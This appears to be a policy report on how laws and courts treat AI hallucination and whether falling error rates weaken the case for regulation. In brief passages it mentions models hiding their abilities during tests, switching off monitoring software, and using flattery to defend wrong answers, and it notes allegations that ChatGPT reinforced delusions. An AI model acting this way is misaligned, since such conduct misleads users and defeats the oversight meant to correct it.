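Developers of language models can avoid FDA review in two ways. They usually don't need the FDA's permission to offer a general-use chatbot that they don't promote for diagnosis, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Congress also exempted some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in January 2026. The exemption relies on doctors to catch mistakes, but even physicians trained in AI did not always do so in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues.

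The US government also sets accuracy requirements as a customer. A July 2025 executive order established a "truth-seeking" principle for the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principle into their contracts.

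Few legal texts come closer than this order to a general duty not to hallucinate, and the part about uncertainty would reward abstention. But the order includes no test or maximum error rate, and it mainly targets what the administration considers ideological bias. An agency could ask a vendor for its AA-Omniscience results, but the order doesn't require this.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

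On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists the states as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), the eight suits rest on state consumer protection laws, the same kind of law Texas used against Pieces.

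The complaints go well beyond hallucination. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide and violence. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports the accusation that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Such advice could be dangerous because the chatbot states something false, leaves something out, or agrees with a user who is wrong.

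Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe while it gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections into the product and that "no system can be perfect". That is true of error rates, but it may not be a complete defense, because consumer law prohibits misleading descriptions of a product even when the product's imperfections are legal.

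"Safe" is much harder to test than "less than one in 100,000". The states could point to individual conversations, and OpenAI could reply that those were a tiny share of the total. A court might then want to know how often ChatGPT gives harmful medical answers, and OpenAI has far better data on that than anyone else. The lawsuits could therefore make error rates on ordinary conversations public, although no statute requires OpenAI to publish them.

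### Invented citations in court

Courts have used existing rules to punish lawyers for citing invented cases. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, is responsible for its contents. The signer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Citing even one invented case can break the rule, whatever the error rate of the model that produced it.

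Courts have since imposed or threatened harsher penalties than the $5,000 fine in *Mata v. Avianca*. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines had not deterred others. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had failed to notice the fakes. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite fake cases risk proceedings for contempt of court. In Charlotin's database, however, only about a fifth of the cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction.

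Some American judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or to certify that a person checked its output. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered such a rule and dropped it in 2024. A disclosure rule may remind lawyers to check, but it adds little because they already have a duty to check every citation. It could also burden careful lawyers as much as careless ones.

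Courts will probably go on expecting lawyers to check citations even if models improve, because looking up a case takes about a minute and a false precedent can make a client lose. Better models could in principle change what counts as a reasonable inquiry. If a legal research tool invented one citation in 100,000, a judge might forgive a lawyer who relied on it.

### Defamation and other claims for harm

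In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon realized that the claim was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

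The court's reasoning about carelessness is the part of the ruling most relevant to error rates. Walters argued, in effect, that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable simply for operating ChatGPT, and gave weight to the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users. A low or falling hallucination rate would help a company make that defense. But this was one trial court's decision on facts unusually favorable to OpenAI, and other courts don't have to follow it.

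Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case. It sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview contained the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts after reading the claim. If it can prove this, Google can't argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody believed the statement. Google might instead invoke Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what others post, but it is doubtful that the law covers text generated by a company's own model.

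German law makes it easier to stop a false statement, because a court can forbid a company to repeat it without having to find that the company was careless. In September 2025 the Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a claim by its chatbot Grok that Campact, a campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The case was about one sentence, so a low overall error rate could not have helped xAI.

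German courts rejected claims over AI output in two other cases. That same month, the Frankfurt regional court refused to act against an AI Overview about a surgical procedure because it did not find the text false when read as a whole. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics but dismissed a further claim over altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters.

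A business that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable for wrong advice even if nobody's reputation suffers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the passenger had no reason to trust that page over the chatbot.

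A new EU directive on defective products applies from December 9, 2026, and covers software, including AI. An injured person will have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not carelessness. It is unclear whether a false answer counts as a defect. The directive's preamble excludes mere information, and in 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper containing a harmful health tip was not a defective product. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose has something in common with both that newspaper and a faulty medical calculator.

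### China

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of their output. An earlier draft would have required the output to be true and accurate. The final version requires effort from the provider instead of a result that a language model could not guarantee.

A court in Hangzhou applied a similar standard in what Chinese media described as the country's first AI hallucination case. A user had asked a chatbot about a university, and the chatbot invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025.

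The court reasoned that a chatbot is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. It also treated the chatbot as a service, so the user had to prove fault, which a claim over a defective product would not have required. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy, and the user had not shown a loss. This reasoning is close to that in *Walters*, although the two courts belong to very different legal systems.

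China also sets a numerical pass mark for the output of AI services. Under security requirements that its cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, a provider must test its model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

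The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing by having the model decline most questions. But the test mainly covers forbidden content, such as threats to the state and discrimination. Inaccuracy is one of its 31 risks and applies only to sensitive services such as medical information, so a general chatbot could pass while getting many ordinary facts wrong.

### What triggers each rule

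The rules fall into four groups according to what brings them into play.

| Trigger | Rules and cases | Role of a measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI output | Rule 11 and similar duties on people who file court documents | Almost none, since one invented case is enough |
| A seller's claim | Pieces, Workado, DoNotPay, part of the states' case against OpenAI | Shows whether an advertised figure is true, but any honestly described rate is legal |
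| Harm done | Defamation, Air Canada, the Hangzhou case, EU product liability | At most evidence of care, and irrelevant where the law doesn't require fault |
| A performance level | Article 15 from December 2027, FDA review of devices, the US truth-seeking principle, China's test | Potentially central, but only China's test has a general pass mark |

The GDPR falls between two groups. It sets a standard of accuracy, like the rules in the last row, but regulators can apply it to a single false statement, as a court would in a defamation case. Europe's rules for general-purpose models fit only loosely with the performance rules, because each developer chooses its own limit.

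One product can fall under several rules at once. Suppose a company advertises a hospital summary tool as "99.9% accurate", and the tool leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a summary. If a doctor then prescribes penicillin, the patient could sue for the harm. The attorney general could challenge the advertisement. If the tool is a medical device, the FDA could also ask whether it still performs as the maker said it would.

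Fewer rules apply to a general chatbot that gives the same patient a wrong dose at home. Its developer may never have advertised an error rate or offered it as a medical device, and no professional has signed the answer. The patient would mostly have to rely on a claim for harm. In countries that require proof of fault, the developer could defend itself by pointing to a warning label and evidence that its models make fewer mistakes than they used to.

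## Whether falling error rates weaken the case for regulation

Governments have limited staff and money, so if hallucination is fading by itself, they could leave it alone and work on other problems. This argument has four premises:

- Hallucination rates are falling.
- They will keep falling without government action.
- The remaining harm is small, or falls on people who chose to use the product.
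- New rules would cost more than they save.

The claim about costs would be enough to support the conclusion by itself, and the other premises are mostly reasons to believe it. A government could accept that error rates are falling and still want a rule that costs little and prevents a lot of harm.

### Who makes the argument

In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen fitted a straight line to the hallucination rates of 72 models on a public leaderboard. The line falls by 3 percentage points a year and reaches zero in February 2027. Nielsen doubted that rates would reach zero by then, but expected hallucination to become insignificant in most fields. He advised companies developing complex AI products to "wait and be happy". The article is about product design and doesn't discuss regulation.

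Several market-oriented writers oppose accuracy rules for reasons other than falling hallucination rates. Much of their recent work responds to a policy statement the FTC (2026) proposed in July. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving its customers if it steers its AI's answers toward undisclosed ideological goals. Ordinary hallucinations would not automatically break the law, according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law* (2026).

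The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) replied that competition already disciplines companies whose chatbots are unreliable, because users can compare products and switch. In a public comment for the Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) proposed teaching people to evaluate AI answers instead of having a regulator decide which models are accurate. The R Street Institute's *Fact Checking in the Age of AI* recommends trusting the market to deal with politically slanted models. Zhang's earlier law article, *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), argues that competition between sources of information can limit the harm chatbots do.

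The four premises come from different people writing for different purposes, and none of them combines all four. The full argument is still worth testing because each premise has some support.

### The best evidence for leaving accuracy to the market

Nielsen describes hallucination as one of the main obstacles to selling AI to large businesses, so developers have a strong incentive to reduce it. Public embarrassment can also push them to fix errors. ICLE cites Google, which quickly revised its chatbot in 2024 after criticism of false and ideologically charged output.

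Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. A law that capped the hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard would have become much stricter in late 2025, when Vectara replaced the leaderboard's articles with longer ones. ICLE recommends that new AI regulations expire unless lawmakers renew them.

Accuracy rules can also delay tools that make fewer mistakes than people. Nielsen cites an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult primary care patients in the United States. He also cites a study that found errors in 36% of the medication lists that trainee doctors gave to patients leaving the hospital. He argues we should compare AI with the people realistically available to do the work, not with the best specialist in the world.

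Suppose a diagnostic tool misdiagnoses 3% of patients, and doctors who see a million patients a year misdiagnose 5%. If a law requires six months of testing before hospitals can use the tool, the delay causes 10,000 extra misdiagnoses. If testing leads to a fix that cuts the tool's error rate to 2.5%, the fix prevents 5,000 misdiagnoses a year, so it takes two years to make up for the delay. But nobody knows the tool's error rate for certain before testing it. If the true rate is 8%, the six months of testing prevent 15,000 misdiagnoses. A testing rule is therefore most valuable when the developer's own error figures are unreliable.

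Existing law covers some of the harm, as the cases against Pieces Technologies and Air Canada show. ICLE accepts that the FTC can act against concrete false claims in advertising, but it cites the warnings AI companies give their users to show that the companies aren't deceiving anyone. Anthropic tells consumers in its terms not to rely on answers without checking them independently, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. If ICLE is right, deception law does little about ordinary hallucinations, and the claim that existing law deals with them has to rest on other laws, such as defamation and negligence.

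### Whether competition will keep pushing rates down

Rates have fallen on most tests of factual questions, though not clearly on tests of summaries. Nielsen's straight line is a weak guide to future rates, since it would predict negative ones from March 2027. Two months before the line reaches zero, Claude Fable 5.2 still gets about 12% of the hard questions in AA-Omniscience wrong. Nielsen used a different test, but hallucination is clearly still significant for questions of that difficulty.

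Competition improves a product most reliably when buyers can judge its quality. R Street's argument about political slant relies on this. If a model is consistently slanted, users notice and share screenshots. Most users can't tell a wrong dose or an invented court case from a correct answer, so they don't know there is an error to share.

Suppose one chatbot gets 2% of health questions wrong and its rival gets 4% wrong. Someone who asks 50 health questions a year would get about one wrong answer from the first and two from the second, and might notice half of them. Nobody could tell from this experience which chatbot is better. A hospital could, because it can pay staff to check several thousand answers before it signs a contract. Consumers benefit from the hospital's checks if their version of the chatbot runs the same model, but not if the free version uses a cheaper one.

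Users notice when a chatbot refuses to answer, so competition may reward a developer for replacing refusals with guesses. This would help explain why the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining prompts. Axios reported in 2025 that AI companies want to reduce hallucinations, but not by sacrificing speed. Tim Sanders of G2 told Axios that the companies have no real incentive to show how confident a model is in its answer.

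It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from competition and how much from law. Western developers reduced error rates before any law set a maximum, and the EU's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. But some of the demand for accuracy comes from the law. Law firms want tools that cite real cases partly because judges fine lawyers who cite fake ones, and hospitals want faithful summaries partly because patients can sue. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues more broadly that markets depend on rules such as consumer protection law. The record suggests that error rates can fall without a legal cap, but it doesn't show whether they would have fallen as far without any legal pressure.

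### Total harm can rise while error rates fall

The harm from hallucination depends on more than the error rate:

expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors uncaught × average severity of an uncaught error

The numbers in the next table are invented. Errors fall from 10% of answers to 2%, but people use the product six times as much and catch fewer of its mistakes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
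| Uses | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Share uncaught | 50% | 70% |
| Uncaught errors | 50,000 | 84,000 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 uses | 50 | 14 |

If severity stays the same, harm per use falls by 72% while total harm rises by 68%. Total harm would rise by 20% even if users kept catching half of the errors, so most of the increase comes from greater use combined with less checking. With the table's error rates and uncaught shares, total harm falls only if use grows less than about 3.6-fold.

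The share of errors that users miss is the least certain number in the formula. People seem to check a system's answers less as they trust it more, but the evidence comes from a few experiments and surveys.

Checking a model's answers doesn't always work either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they believed were wrong. The model often used flattery and other persuasion techniques to defend its answers instead of correcting the mistake.

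Errors may be more common in the uses where they matter most, so multiplying the overall error rate by the average severity can understate the harm. Suppose 90% of uses are trivial, with an error rate of 1% and a severity of 1, and the other 10% are serious, with an error rate of 11% and a severity of 100. The overall error rate is 2%, and the average severity across all uses is 10.9. Multiplying these gives a harm of about 0.22 per use before any checking, but the true figure is 1.11, about five times as high. This calculation is correct only if it uses the average severity of the errors themselves, about 55 here. A regulator therefore needs separate error rates for medical, legal and financial questions, not just one average for the whole product.

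### Benefits grow with use as well

The public can be better off even when total harm rises, because benefits can rise faster. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1 and an uncaught error costs $10. After the change, the net benefit of the product in the table rises more than twelvefold, from $400,000 to about $5 million, while total harm rises by two thirds. Cars and electricity also cause more accidents when more people use them, but few people would judge them by accidents alone.

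The $5 million is probably too high, because it counts every correct answer as a gain. Some users could have found the same answer on a website or asked a pharmacist. For them, a correct answer only saves time or money, and an uncaught error leaves them worse off than if they had not used the model.

Lawmakers would do better to ask how much harm a particular rule would prevent and how much it would cost. The next table compares two versions of a hypothetical rule that prevents a fifth of the uncaught errors, one costing $120,000 a year in total and the other 5 cents per use.

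| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $100,000 | $168,000 |
| Cost of the rule with a fixed price | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of the rule with a price per use | $50,000 | $300,000 |

The rule with a fixed cost becomes worth having after the change, because the same spending now protects six times as many uses. The rule with a cost per use stops being worth having, because each use now carries less harm to prevent. Testing a model and publishing the results has a largely fixed cost, whereas the cost of requiring a person to check every answer grows with use. When error rates fall and use grows, the case for compulsory human checking therefore weakens, while the case for testing and disclosure can become stronger.

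This calculation attributes every avoided error to the rule. If the developer would have fixed half of those errors anyway, the benefit is half as large. Faster voluntary progress by developers therefore weakens the case for any rule that requires what they already do.

### People who never chose the product

The argument that users accept the risk doesn't apply to people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot. Wolf River Electric says it lost contracts after customers read a false claim about it in Google's AI Overviews. The company couldn't have avoided this by switching search engines, because its customers chose which one they used. Patients are in a similar position when a doctor relies on an AI summary of their records, and so are people whose opponents in court cite cases invented by AI.

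Education would reduce some of this harm. Nielsen cites a four-hour course on evaluating websites that raised college students' average score from 4 to 7 on a 13-point test. That is a large gain for so short a course, but the students still missed nearly half the points. Education also does little to motivate people to check claims. A customer who reads that a solar company is in legal trouble can hire another one, so checking the claim benefits the company more than the customer.

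The competition between sources that Zhang proposes should work best on public questions that many outlets cover. If a chatbot misreports an election result, its users will soon hear the right one elsewhere. But no newspaper will correct a false summary of one patient's allergies. People also rarely open the links in Google's AI summaries, so they may never see a source that disagrees.

### What a rule would cost

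The drawbacks of regulation depend heavily on the type of rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing reduces competition, because fewer companies can enter the market and those that do must standardize their products to get a license. The paper is about government vetting of the most powerful models, but the same reasoning would apply to a license for medical chatbots. It would hardly apply to a duty to publish error rates.

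Inserra and colleagues argue that if a regulator could punish a company for answers that differ from what users expect, every update would carry a legal risk, even one meant to improve accuracy. They also doubt that a regulator could tell a hallucination from deliberate bias. This is a good objection to rules about balance or ideology, but it is weaker for questions with an agreed answer, such as whether a court decision exists.

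American accuracy rules may also be unconstitutional. ICLE notes that in 2012 the Supreme Court refused to recognize a general exception to free speech for false statements, in the case of a man who lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. ICLE argues by analogy with search engines and social media that chatbot answers deserve similar protection. If courts agree, the government would need an exceptionally strong justification for capping false answers. Advertising gets less protection, so a ban on misleading claims about error rates would be easier to defend in court than a cap on the errors.

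Neither ICLE nor Inserra and colleagues estimate how much a rule on hallucination would cost or save. Their comments give good reasons to reject some rules, but they don't show that every possible rule would cost more than it saves.

### The accuracy paradox

Li, Yi and Chen (2026) argue in *Accuracy paradox* that a narrow focus on accuracy can worsen other harms or create new ones. As measured accuracy rises, users assume that each answer is reliable and stop checking. Li and colleagues think that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would be a serious problem in law or medicine, because users couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

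They also describe harms that would remain if a model never stated anything false. One ChatGPT user reported that the chatbot promoted a nutrition program, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer called it a hallucination, but a developer could design a chatbot to do the same using only correct prices and product details. Models can also flatter users, or present the majority view on a disputed question as if everyone agreed. Li and colleagues fear that if the law rewards accuracy alone, developers will make their models give safe, conventional answers that leave out minority views.

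Li and colleagues call improving accuracy "necessary, but insufficient". They propose a three-part "epistemic impact assessment". An auditor would examine the developer's safeguards, then the model's tendency to hallucinate, abstain and signal doubt, and finally whether users of a particular product can check and challenge its answers. They say current EU law doesn't cover these issues well. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) found that US law was more flexible but lacked coherent safeguards against the harms of hallucination.

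Users could become complacent as they come to trust more accurate models, but this is a danger mainly where they now catch nearly every mistake. If errors fall from 10% of answers to 2% and severity stays the same, users who already miss more than a fifth of the errors can't suffer more harm per use, even if they stop checking answers.

Some of the evidence also concerns AI use in general rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with 293 writers in which stories written with AI help were more alike than those written without it. Both groups wrote fiction, and the experiment didn't compare models of different accuracy, so it can't show that making models more accurate makes people's writing more uniform.

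Another problem is that their definition of hallucination includes flattery, bias and oversimplification, which have different causes and need different remedies. A ban on hidden advertising could deal with the nutrition program without any measure of hallucination. Requiring models to present several views would also force a regulator to decide which views to include, which is what Inserra and colleagues want to prevent.

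Still, Li and colleagues identify a gap in the argument that falling error rates weaken the case for regulation. A government that tracked only the hallucination rate could conclude that chatbots had become safe even as they became better at selling things to people who trusted them.

### Rules written for hallucination alone

In the University of Glasgow law thesis *Regulating Hallucination Risks in Large Language Models Across Their Lifecycle*, Linyi Xu (2026) argues that general AI laws can't deal adequately with hallucination. Xu finds that neither the EU nor China treats hallucination as a separate legal category, and that both place it under broader headings such as misinformation or inaccuracy.

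Xu divides a model's life into five stages: design, pretraining, fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. Hallucinations can originate at any of them, for example from bad training data or from later training that rewards confident answers. A law that covers only the finished service therefore addresses the problem late. Xu considers it a weakness that China's rules concentrate on deployment and output, and a strength that the EU's cover more of the process, but China can change its rules faster than the EU.

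The thesis recommends different rules for different uses. Factual questions would need strict and immediate regulation because false answers do more harm there. Creative work would need much less because users often want invention. This fits the harm formula well, since severity varies much more between uses than between leading models.

The proposal would be hard to apply to a general chatbot, though. In one conversation, a user might ask for a short story about a nurse, then for the correct dose of the drug in the story. The developer would need software that recognizes the change from fiction to fact, and that software would make mistakes too.

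A law limited to hallucination would also fail to cover omissions, which made up most of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians in San Francisco. A rule covering every serious error in clinical summaries would protect patients better than a rule covering only hallucinations in every kind of product.

Xu acknowledges that detailed rules burden small companies most and that fixed categories can soon go out of date. A hallucination law would have both problems. If invented facts became rare and most remaining errors were omissions or bad reasoning, the law would keep imposing costs after it had lost its main purpose.

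### Hallucination beside the risks of frontier models

In the second half of 2026, the US debate about federal AI law focused mostly on dangers other than hallucination. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

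These bills target dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over AI. A hallucination rate is a poor measure of either. A model that invents half the steps of a cyberattack is less useful to a criminal than one that gets them all right, so a model can become more dangerous as it hallucinates less. Loss of control depends on what a model does when it acts by itself. A model could answer every factual question correctly and still switch off the software that monitors it. Li and colleagues also point out that a model that hides its abilities during a test can score well on accuracy.

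Unreliable models can cause accidents, such as when an AI agent deletes a company's files because it hallucinated a backup. Lower error rates would help prevent such accidents. But it would be a mistake to cite hallucination rates as a reason to pass or reject the frontier bills.

The goals of accuracy and security can conflict. In 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 over security concerns. According to Inserra and colleagues, Anthropic then re-released the model with filters that send questions on certain topics to less capable models, whose answers are less complete and accurate. A regulator concerned with cyberattacks might call this a success, even though it would be a step backward if judged only on accuracy.

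Governments have to choose where to put their AI experts. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million a year to do its work under the administration's AI plan. If the same few people had to test models for both cyber risks and hallucination, there would be a good case for starting with cyber risks, since one successful attack could do enormous damage.

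Other bodies, however, do much of the work on hallucination. The FDA reviews medical devices, state attorneys general investigate advertising, and judges punish lawyers for fake citations. Moving a medical device specialist to cybersecurity would help little. Congress could therefore have the federal testing center prioritize frontier risks while these bodies continue to work on accuracy.

### How each policy should respond to changing rates

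A good policy would loosen if harm fell and tighten if it rose, without a new law each time. The main options differ in how well they do this.

| Policy | If rates fall | If rates rise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure standards | Keep the duty, but test less often | Test more often and warn users | Few consumers read the figures |
| Thresholds for particular sectors | Tighten the limit if a better tool is available, or drop it if serious errors become rare | Suspend the product until its maker fixes it | Tests and limits become outdated |
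| Liability | No change, since fewer injuries mean fewer claims | No change, since more injuries mean more claims | Slow, expensive and of little use for small losses |
| No new rule | Continue | Reconsider | The government may not notice the rise |

Falling error rates weaken the case for requiring disclosure less than the case for other regulation. Buyers can reward an accurate product only if they can recognize it, so relying on the market to improve accuracy requires good public data. R Street prefers to leave transparency to contracts between companies and users, partly because details of how a model works are trade secrets. But a company can publish its error rate on medical questions without revealing how it built the model. Disclosure can also help people who never read the figures themselves, because journalists, insurers and corporate buyers read them.

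The standard would have to specify the questions, the grader and the measure, or each company would choose those that made its product look best. Tests also need more questions as errors become rarer. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 randomly chosen answers without an error, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Thresholds make most sense for narrow products that can do serious harm, such as software that recommends doses. A limit based on how people perform at the same task would stay useful longer than a fixed percentage. If doctors make a serious error in 2% of summaries, regulators should allow a tool that does so in 1%, even if a newer one has a rate of 0.5%. Banning the older tool would force a hospital that can't afford the newer one to go back to the higher human error rate. An expiry date, as ICLE suggests, would force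 lawmakers to check whether the limit still serves a purpose.

Liability adjusts automatically, because a company pays in proportion to the harm its product causes. The R Street Institute objects that lawsuits are slow and expensive and produce scattered precedents about obsolete technology. Liability also handles small, widespread losses poorly. If a chatbot's wrong advice costs a million people $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but hardly anyone would sue alone over $5. Liability works better for a few large injuries, particularly to people who never chose the product.

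Leaving the law as it is makes sense where errors do little harm, users notice them and nobody else is affected, as with recipe ideas or film recommendations. Even then, a government should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to change the law, such as a doubling of serious errors in an independent sample of conversations. Without published error rates, it would probably learn of such a rise only from lawsuits and news reports, after the harm had happened.
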